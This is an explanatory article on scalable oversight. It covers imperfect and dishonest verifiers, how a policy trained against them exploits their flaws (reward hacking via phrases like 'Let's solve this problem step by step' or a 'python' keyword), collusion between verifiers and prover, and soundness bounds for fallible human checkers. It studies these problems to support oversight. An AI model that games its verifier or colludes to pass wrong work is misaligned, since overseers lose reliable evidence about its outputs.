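# Unreliable and dishonest verifiers in scalable oversight: formal models and what they guarantee

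## What is a verifier in scalable oversight, and how can its reports be wrong?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Its methods depend on verifiers, which are people, models or procedures that report whether a claim or piece of work is correct. Examples include a mathematician refereeing a proof, a test suite for a program, and a language model grading another model's answer. Any of these can be wrong, and a verifier with something to gain can also be dishonest. Mathematical work on the subject aims to establish what an overseer can still conclude from such reports, especially when nobody has the correct answers to compare them with.

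### Why the checker is often weaker than the system it checks

Developers need verifiers to evaluate a model, and need them even more to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a verifier computes a reward for each one, and the training algorithm makes answers with high rewards more likely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the reward can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no single person can manage the security of a large computer network, or understand enough of it to judge how well a machine is doing the job. The same is true of economic policy. Growth over several years would eventually show whether a policy worked, but that is far too slow for training.

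Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's work by comparing its final answer with an answer key or running its code against tests. Even these verifiers make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. As *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out, a perfect verifier is often too expensive or technically infeasible, so developers use a cheaper, imperfect one.

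Research work has no answer key. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems and notes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Mathematicians at least agree on what a proof is. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about the safety of the next model.

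### The basic terms

Suppose an AI system submits a sixty-page proof, and three verifiers, A, B and C, each read it and report pass or fail. The AI system is usually called the prover, because it makes a claim and argues for it, honestly or not. Ground truth is the correct answer to the question being asked, which here is whether the proof is valid. A proof with a fatal gap is invalid even if its theorem is true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) defines ground truth as a function that assigns true or false to every statement. Theorems can refer to this function even though neither the prover nor the verifier can look up its values.

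A false pass is a verifier's acceptance of wrong work, and a false fail is its rejection of correct work. Their rates are conditional probabilities:

$$\text{false-pass rate}=P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong}),\qquad \text{false-fail rate}=P(\text{fail}\mid\text{correct}).$$

A false-pass rate of 10% means the verifier passes one in ten of the wrong proofs it checks. The share of passed proofs that are wrong can be higher or lower than 10%, because it also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are wrong.

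Soundness and completeness are properties of the whole checking procedure, including any conversation between prover and verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) use the standard definition from the theory of interactive proofs. A procedure is complete if it accepts every true claim, honestly defended, with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$, and sound if it rejects every false claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$, whatever prover defends it. They also require $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. This excludes a verifier that ignores the proof and accepts at random with probability $p$, since it has $\epsilon_c=1-p$ and $\epsilon_s=p$, which sum to 1.

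Conditional independence is a property of several verifiers together. A and B will often agree simply because both are usually right, and there is nothing suspicious in that. Their errors are conditionally independent if, given the correct answer, A's error tells nothing about B's. For a wrong proof this means

$$P(\text{A and B pass}\mid\text{wrong})=P(\text{A passes}\mid\text{wrong})\times P(\text{B passes}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

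### Four models of a bad report

Suppose the submitted proof is wrong, and verifiers A, B and C have each passed 10% of wrong proofs in the past. Several quite different kinds of verifier could have this false-pass rate.

The mildest model is random error. For example, A loses concentration on page 40 and misses the gap. Under the definition Egashira and colleagues use, a random error does not depend on the question or the submitted answer, given whether the answer is correct. If the three verifiers also err independently, all three pass the wrong proof with probability $0.1^3=0.001$, and at least two pass it with probability 0.028. Asking A again helps, because A will probably catch the gap on a second reading.

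A systematic error is one that a verifier repeats on the same kind of input. Suppose the mistake in one of every ten wrong proofs is an invalid exchange of a limit and an integral, and A always misses this mistake but catches all others. A's false-pass rate is still 10%, but its chance of passing any particular wrong proof is either 0 or 1, and a second reading gives the same verdict as the first. If B and C have the same blind spot, three passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance that all three pass a wrong proof is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

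Language models that act as verifiers seem to fall between these extremes, and not very close to independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. The three were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges. The task was not proof-checking, but if false passes on proofs had the same correlation, A and B would both pass a wrong proof with probability $0.01+0.56\times0.09\approx0.06$, six times the probability under independence.

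*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language inference and found them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of those errors may be defensible readings. However, a preference task gave a similar figure of 2.0 independent votes, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to ambiguous items.

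In a strategic misreport, a verifier reports something other than what it believes because doing so benefits it. Suppose the client who wants the theorem pays each verifier 100 for a pass and 40 for a fail. All three see the gap in the proof but report a pass. Here the overseer can change the payments. If an auditor re-examines the proof with probability one half and fines each false pass 200, then a false pass earns $100-\tfrac12\times200=0$ on average and a fail earns 40, so a verifier earns more by reporting honestly (any fine above 120 would do). This remedy requires an auditor who can find the truth. Peer prediction tries to avoid that requirement by scoring reports on how well they predict one another.

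In the harshest model, the analyst assumes nothing about motives, and some verifiers may report anything. They may know the correct answer, see the other reports first, and collude with each other or with the prover. If C alone lies, while A and B make independent random errors, a majority vote passes the wrong proof whenever A or B errs, which happens with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Requiring unanimity lowers this to 0.01, but then C can block every correct proof by voting against it. If B and C lie together, they control the majority verdict.

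| What A, B and C do | Chance that all three pass the wrong proof | Chance that at least two pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Random, independent errors | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Systematic error, one blind spot in common | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strategic misreport, all three earn more for a pass | 1 | 1 |
| Arbitrary lying by C only | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Coordinated lying by B and C | 0.1 | 1 |

The models range from mild to harsh depending on how much they allow a faulty verifier to do, but a harsher model doesn't always mean more damage in a particular case. In this example, three badly paid verifiers do worse than two liars. A guarantee against arbitrary lying also covers the milder faults, but only if the number of faulty verifiers stays within a limit. If all three verifiers may report anything, we can conclude nothing from their reports.

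### Average accuracy and the worst case

A verifier's record of catching 90% of wrong proofs is an average over the wrong proofs it was tested on. Soundness is a worst-case bound, so it has to hold for every false claim and every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day explain the difference using a verifier of computer programs. Training it to minimise expected loss makes it probably right about a new program, even if a prover could still find incorrect code that it accepts. Training it to minimise worst-case loss gives it a low chance of error on any code. To examine worst-case performance experimentally, they ran the verifier ten times on each test item and counted the items it got wrong every time. This count only samples the worst case, so it does not prove a bound, but an ordinary accuracy score would not show these repeated failures.

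The average is good enough as long as provers do not adapt to the verifier, but training makes them adapt. When a prover earns reward for each pass, the training algorithm reinforces whatever A passes. If A's errors are systematic, the exchange of limit and integral can spread until every wrong proof contains it. A's false-pass rate then goes from 10% to 100%, although A has not changed and would still score 90% on the old test set. This can happen without the prover intending to deceive. If A's errors are random, training has no such pattern to exploit, but a wrong proof can still pass if the overseer lets the prover resubmit it. At a false-pass rate of 10% per reading, 22 independent readings by A produce at least one pass with probability $1-0.9^{22}\approx0.90$.

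Egashira and colleagues tested the difference by training two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where an exact checker exists, and deliberately adding errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. A checker that also passed any answer containing the word "python" ruined training, because the model learned to write Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi put the resulting accuracy at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. The initial false-pass rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Training could collapse even when the rate began very low, and one asymmetric pattern of errors caused a collapse while its symmetric counterpart, with a strictly higher error rate, only kept accuracy below its normal level.

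Verifiers that nobody has deliberately degraded make similar errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The rate at which the verifier wrongly gave credit, as judged by a stronger panel, started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three model sizes tested. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same with human reviewers, because training for approval should leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They have not measured this, but their argument is consistent with the experiments.

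Not every flaw in a verifier is exploitable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model against several degraded verifiers and scored every output with an exact one. Flaws that preserved the ranking of outputs did no harm, but a verifier that accepted too readily lowered true reward in every replication. A worst-case bound will therefore often be too pessimistic about a given prover. To rely on this, however, the overseer would have to know beforehand which flaws training can reach, because exploitation can't be detected from the reward alone. For example, if a model's answers go from 50% correct and 10% wrong but accepted to 40% correct and 45% wrong but accepted, the reward rises from 0.60 to 0.85 even though fewer answers are correct.

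Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training takes this path. They also prove that, for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, the full training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Finding out whether any are wrong therefore requires outside information about correctness, for instance from audits, rather than more reports from that verifier.

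A worst-case bound is sometimes easy to get. Zhang and colleagues consider the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which breaks down into $J$ separate requirements. The organiser draws one at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict passes this check with probability at most $1-1/J$. For 50 requirements that is 98%, much higher than A's 10%, but the bound holds however the AI system answers, and further random draws lower it.

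### Debate and amplification

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. The verifier is a judge, a person or model weaker than the debaters. The judge decides which debater won and reports the result to the training process, which rewards the winner.

In amplification, a person who cannot answer a hard question breaks it into easier subquestions and gives each one to a copy of the model being trained. The copies report their answers to the person, who combines them into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to predict that combined answer. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference from debate is that independent copies handle the subquestions, rather than a debater with a side to defend.

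### The two questions for a formal treatment

A formal treatment of any of these arrangements must state what it assumes about the verifier and what follows from that. Zhang and colleagues assume that a human carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, and that the checks themselves pass false claims at no more than a known rate. From this they bound the probability that any prover gets a false claim accepted. In the earlier formal analyses of debate, as they point out, a human's judgments define what is correct, and the proofs show how few such judgments an efficient algorithm needs to catch a wrong claim. Under that assumption, a blind spot shared by A, B and C would not count as an error.

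## What is a verdict worth when the verifier's error rates are known?

Suppose verifier A passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and the overseer knows both rates. A then works like a noisy communication channel whose input is whether the proof is correct and whose output is the verdict. The overseer sees only the verdict and has to infer from it whether the proof is correct.

### From error rates to odds

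Bayes' rule does this, and its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a proof is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. A proof is both correct and passed with probability $P(\text{correct})\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})$, and both wrong and passed with probability $P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

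The last factor is the likelihood ratio of a pass, the true-pass rate divided by the false-pass rate. For A it is $0.9/0.1=9$.

If half of the submitted proofs are correct, the prior odds are 1, the odds after a pass are 9, and a passed proof is correct with probability 90%. If only 1% are correct, a pass raises the odds from $1/99$ to $9/99$, a probability of about 8%. Among 10,000 such proofs, A passes 90 of the 100 correct ones and 990 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 90 of the 1,080 passed proofs are correct. A pass from A multiplies the odds by 9 in both cases, and the final probabilities differ only because the prover submits a different share of correct proofs.

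A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A verifier that passes 90% of correct proofs and 90% of wrong ones has this ratio, even though its true-pass rate is as high as A's. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that stacking any number of such verifiers never raises accuracy above its starting point. A ratio below 1 is more useful, because the overseer can reverse the verdicts.

Published error figures do not always allow this calculation. Gupta and Joshi list error figures of 16.2% and 33.6% for a language-model verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same percentages for 81 false fails and 168 false passes among 500 answers. These are shares of all the answers, so the false-fail rate among correct answers and the false-pass rate among wrong answers must both be higher. If half of the 500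 answers were correct, the verifier passed 169 of 250 correct answers and 168 of 250 wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is almost exactly 1.

The likelihood ratios of passes from several verifiers can be multiplied together only if the verifiers' errors are conditionally independent. Passes from three independent verifiers like A multiply the odds by $9^3=729$, which raises a prior of 1% to 88%. If a verifier's errors are all systematic, a second pass from it leaves the odds unchanged.

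### Selection among candidates

Suppose a system generates 20 candidate proofs, runs A on each and shows the overseer one that passed. If all 20 are wrong and A's errors are independent, at least one passes with probability $1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$. If exactly one is correct, that probability is $1-0.1\times0.9^{19}\approx0.99$. The likelihood ratio between these two cases is only about 1.12, so learning that at least one candidate passed would raise a 50% chance that the batch contains a correct proof to about 53%. To interpret a pass, an overseer therefore needs to know how many candidates the system tried.

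Generating more candidates does not solve this. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $t$ the true-pass rate and $f$ the false-pass rate. Each candidate passes with probability $s=tp+f(1-p)$. If the system submits the first of $N$ candidates to pass, then

$$P(\text{submits a correct answer})=\frac{tp}{s}\times\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The first factor is the probability that a passed candidate is correct, which does not depend on $N$. The second is the probability that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds when the system picks at random among the candidates that passed, provided candidates are independent given the task. With A as the verifier and $p=0.01$, the ceiling is again 8%. Among 500 candidates, at least one is correct with probability 99.3%, but the system submits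 a correct one only 8% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. For several weak models, a program that passed was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match that accuracy.

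They also assigned a reward of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even when computation carried no penalty. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. If 90% of attempts are correct on an easy task and 1% on a hard one, an answer that passes verifier A is correct 99% of the time on the easy task and 8% on the hard one. The easy task usually produces a pass at the first attempt, so the extra attempts go mostly to the hard task, where most passes are false.

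Those models are now old. Iyengar's preprint of October 2026 finds the ceiling again in released data covering 26 models and several kinds of verifier, but many of those models are from the same period, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how current systems perform. It also finds that on HumanEval+, the chance that a wrong program passes the original tests rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A false-pass rate measured on one generator therefore does not transfer to another. This is compatible with the result of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passed programs that are wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program, then 12% of the weak model's passed programs are wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong model's. The strong model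 writes far fewer wrong programs, which outweighs its higher false-pass rate.

Reward models give a score rather than a verdict, and for them Iyengar could remove most of this effect by resetting the passing threshold for each generator. This correction is not available for a fixed test suite, which has no threshold to reset.

Asking more judges may not help either. Iyengar drew verdicts at random from a pool of eight language-model judges and compared one verdict with a majority of nine. On MATH-500, the majority raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the likelihood ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority is more likely than a single judge to accept such answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fewer judges accepted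 the wrong answers. There the majority raised the ratio by about 40%, and success with 64 candidates improved by 4.8 percentage points.

False fails matter most when there are few candidates. In one test on software repair, filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected correct patch had no replacement. To address this, Iyengar proposes labeling a small pilot sample, measuring the error rates on it, and using those rates to choose the number of samples, judges and thresholds. This method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, but it requires someone who can label the pilot sample.

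### Correcting a noisy reward

When a verdict is the reward for the model in training (the policy), a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. If the verifier's error rates are known, we should be able to correct the reward for them. Cai and colleagues work out two ways to do this.

Let $r$ be the reward a perfect verifier would give and $\tilde r$ the observed one. Write $\rho_0$ for the false-pass rate and $\rho_1$ for the false-fail rate, with $\rho_0+\rho_1<1$. A wrong answer earns $\rho_0$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho_1$. One line covers both cases:

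$$E[\tilde r\mid r]=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r.$$

Solving for $r$ gives the backward correction,

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, the denominator is 0.7, so a pass is worth $0.9/0.7\approx1.286$ and a fail is worth $-0.1/0.7\approx-0.143$. A correct answer passes 80% of the time and earns $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$ on average. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time and earns $0.1\times1.286-0.9\times0.143=0$ on average. A perfect verifier would give the same average rewards.

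The denominator is the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, so it is zero exactly when the likelihood ratio is 1. When it is close to zero, the corrected rewards become extreme and individual updates become very noisy. For example, with a true-pass rate of 0.5 and a false-pass rate of 0.4, the corrected reward is 6 for a pass and $-4$ for a fail.

The forward correction avoids this division and needs only the false-fail rate, $\rho_1$. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by $\rho_1$ after a pass and by $\rho_1-1$ after a fail. In the example these weights are $0.2$ and $-0.8$. A correct answer then gets an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and a wrong answer gets $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$. On average, the update lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly changing that of correct ones. Correct answers still become more likely, because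 the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as one from perfect rewards.

However, uncorrected training also moves in the right direction on average if the error rates are fixed. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update, and multiplying every reward by 0.7 only makes the step shorter. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion by modeling the training dynamics. In its model, wrong answers die out if the true-pass rate exceeds the false-pass rate, drift if the two are equal, and take over if the true-pass rate is lower. The case for a correction therefore depends on its effect in finite batches, which has to be tested by experiment.

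To estimate the false-fail rate during training, Cai and colleagues use appeals. A rule-based checker supplies the main reward, and a small language-model verifier called TinyV re-examines a random 10% of the answers it rejected. Suppose the checker passes 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 of 60 appeals. That suggests 100 false fails in total, and a false-fail rate of $100/(100+400)=0.2$. The estimate assumes that TinyV's reversals are right and that the rule-based checker has no false passes. (Learning error rates without any trusted answers is a separate problem.)

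They trained four small models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy in percent.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
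| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models. The forward correction's advantage is less clear when a model gets eight attempts and needs only one success. In that setting, the smaller Qwen model scored 42.4 with the correction and 42.6 with the plain checker, and Llama scored 26.8 and 27.7.

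It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the correction. The standard algorithm in these experiments, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for the same question from each reward and divides by the spread. Cai and colleagues point out that this normalization cancels either correction almost completely, because both only shift and rescale the reward. They therefore omit it from the corrected runs, which means those runs differ from ordinary GRPO in both the rewards and the normalization. A run with uncorrected rewards and the same fixed scaling as the corrected runs would separate the two effects.

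In one of their robustness tests, the false-pass rate was 20% and the false-fail rate was 5% or 45%, depending on the format of the answer. The smaller Qwen model's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% with uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Correct answers were still far more likely to pass than wrong ones in every format (at least 55% against 20%), so according to the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, uncorrected training should have improved the model. Something beyond the average error rates must have contributed to the gap.

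### When the policy learns which errors pay

Both corrections assume that the verifier's errors are random, not systematic. Language-model judges badly violate this assumption. Cai and colleagues cite false-pass rates of 35% to 66.8% for answers that merely open with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

If the false-pass rate is again 0.1 and the false-rejection rate 0.2, and all the false passes come from wrong answers with such an opening, which always pass, then each of these answers gets a backward-corrected reward of 1.286. A correct answer averages 1, because the verifier sometimes rejects it. So the policy earns more by using the phrase than by being right. The correction can't change that, because it only shifts and scales rewards, which preserves their order. As training makes the phrase more common, the false-pass rate can rise above the true-pass rate of 80%.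 The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and a pass becomes evidence that the answer is wrong. Appeals would miss these false passes, because they re-examine only rejected answers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend strengthening the verifier whenever superficial features predict its verdicts.

It is less clear how often this happens with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Its false-pass rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, which caps the likelihood ratio of a pass at about 1.2 for the strong generator. This compares two generators, though, rather than following one policy through training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of natural gaps in test suites, found no growth in the share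 of false passes during training in any of the three families it examined. Even so, close to half of the reward wrongly given because of those gaps went to solutions with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

A verifier's average error rates are not enough to predict whether training will stall or collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that even the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate predicted this poorly. An overseer can keep auditing the current policy's answers that the verifier passed, but each new estimate describes the policy before its next update. A soundness bound would also cover every later policy.

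## Can a fallible checker certify a claim made by an adversarial prover?

The theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff founded in the 1980s, provides many soundness bounds. But it assumes the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly as prescribed, which human verifiers don't do.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose a wine taster claims that two bottles contain different wines, and the verifier can't taste any difference. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass from it, and asks the taster which bottle it came from. If the wines differ, the taster can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the taster can only guess, and is right half the time. A false claim passes five rounds with probability $1/2^5$, about 3%.

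The verifier in this example is much weaker than the prover but still gets a bound, because the prover cannot predict its questions. In the general theory, the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier is a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time. As Hammond and Adam-Day recall, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such a verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that these claims include some the verifier could not settle alone.

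If the verifier sometimes writes down the wrong bottle, a false claim can survive a round either because the taster guessed right or because the verifier made that mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for both in a September 2026 preprint.

### Two numbers for each check

Two numbers describe each check. The ideal false-pass bound, $q$, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes when the human carries out the check correctly. The execution bound, $c$, is a lower limit on the probability that the human carries it out correctly. Both bounds must hold after every possible dialogue with every possible prover.

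A false claim fails if the human executes the check correctly and the check exposes the falsehood, which happens with probability at least $c(1-q)$. In all other cases we have to assume the worst, which is a pass. The implemented false-pass bound is therefore

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

In the conference-schedule example, if there are 10 requirements and the organiser draws one at random for each check, then $q=1-1/10=0.9$. If the organiser compares the records correctly 95% of the time, then $\bar q=1-0.95\times0.1=0.905$.

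The organiser keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, here about 1.105, and a single failure ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a target $\delta$, the organiser accepts only when the evidence value reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for $\delta=5\%$. Thirty passes bring the value to only 19.98, so the organiser needs 31.

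### Why the threshold works

If the organiser always made exactly 31 checks of this kind, we could multiply the bounds and get $0.905^{31}\approx4.5\%$. But a reviewer may want to choose stronger or weaker checks as the dialogue develops, and to stop once there is enough evidence. The prover's answers can influence these choices, so the proof has to cover checks chosen this way too, as well as early stopping.

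The proof can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each check passing. A pass multiplies the money by $1/\bar q$, and a failure loses all of it. When the claim is false, a pass has probability at most $\bar q$, so on average the gambler has no more money after the bet than before it. This holds whatever the earlier results were, which makes the gambler's money a supermartingale, so no choice of bets or stopping time can raise its average above the initial dollar.

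Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars. If this happened in more than 5% of runs, the average would exceed $0.05\times20=1$ dollar, which is impossible. The same argument works for any threshold $1/\delta$, and the result is called Ville's inequality. So no prover can get a given false claim accepted with probability above $\delta$, even if it adapts every answer to the dialogue and the checks are not independent.

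This guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim, so a prover that may keep submitting new false schedules can still get one through.

### What a true claim has to survive

More checks protect against false claims, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. Let $a$ be a lower limit on the probability that an honest prover gives an adequate reply, meaning one that passes a correctly executed check. A true claim passes all $n$ checks with probability at least $(ac)^n$. Even if the prover's replies are always adequate, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim in the schedule review is only $0.95^{31}\approx0.20$.

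When each check is stronger, fewer checks are needed and acceptance is better evidence that the claim is true. With $q=0.5$ and $c=0.98$, the implemented bound is 0.51. Five checks are enough, since $0.51^5\approx0.035$, and a prover that is always adequate gets a true claim accepted with probability at least $0.98^5\approx0.90$. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of at least $0.904/0.0345\approx26$, compared with $0.204/0.0453\approx4.5$ for the 31-check schedule review.

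The soundness target sets a minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets a maximum. An overseer who also wants to accept at least 80% of true claims can use between 5 and 11 of the stronger checks. For the schedule, the same completeness target allows at most 4 checks while soundness requires at least 31, so these bounds can't guarantee both targets for any number of checks.

The 0.20 figure is pessimistic because the bounds assume that slips always let false claims through and always block true ones. If a slip instead reverses the correct result, a false schedule passes a check with probability at most $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$. Twenty checks would then be enough, and a true schedule would pass them all with probability 0.36.

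Checking all 10 requirements once would be better still. A false schedule could then pass only if the organiser misjudged every requirement it violates, which has probability at most 5%, and a true one would pass with probability at least $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$.

### What the execution bound leaves out

The execution bound has to hold for the particular question and answer the human is checking, so an average success rate can't establish it. An organiser might check 19 of 20 requirements perfectly but always misread the one that involves a change of time zone. The organiser is then right 95% of the time, but $c$ is still 0 for that requirement, and a schedule that violates only that requirement passes every check.

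The theorem therefore covers random human errors, even if their frequency varies with the dialogue, but not systematic ones. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a prover may give accurate answers in a form that makes the human more likely to make a mistake. An experiment with cooperative provers would miss this effect.

### Many small checks or one large check

A single check of the whole claim can be exact ($q=0$), but its false-pass bound is then $1-c$, where $c$ is the probability that the human performs the check correctly. If $c=0.94$, the overseer can't guarantee a false-pass probability below 6%. Several small checks can achieve a lower bound because their individual bounds multiply.

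For example, suppose a prover claims that $\mathbf{C}$ is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$. Multiplying them out takes 15,600 arithmetic operations, while Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 test takes 2,340. The verifier draws a random vector $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{B}t)$ with $\mathbf{C}t$. If an entry of $\mathbf{C}$ is wrong, changing the entry of $t$ that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results. At most one of those two values can therefore make the results agree, so $q=0.5$.

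Zhang and colleagues compare full multiplication with repeated Freivalds checks, using the same total effort for each. The targets are at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance. They assume that a person carries out the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which gives an upper bound of 6.2% on false acceptance and misses the first target. Five Freivalds checks meet both targets, with false acceptance of at most 3.3% and true acceptance of at least 91.1%.

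A true claim must pass every small check, and the reviewer can spend only part of their effort on each. In this example, the reviewer must perform each small check correctly about 98.9% of the time, whereas 95% would be enough for the single multiplication. Small checks are therefore better only if they are easy enough for the reviewer to reach this higher reliability with less effort on each.

Whether they are is an empirical question, and the numbers here are assumptions. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental load of the multiplication, it meets both targets too, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%. In earlier experiments they cite, where each human judge saw only one step of an argument, judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

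### Simulations with two language models

Zhang and colleagues have tested their protocol in simulations but not on people. In the simulations, one language model answers a question and breaks its argument into checkable subclaims, and another accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part of the argument. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert-level questions. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

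| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 1.5 |
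| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 2.0 |

The same pair of Claude models gave a useful signal on GPQA Diamond but probably none on the harder questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the parts that mattered.

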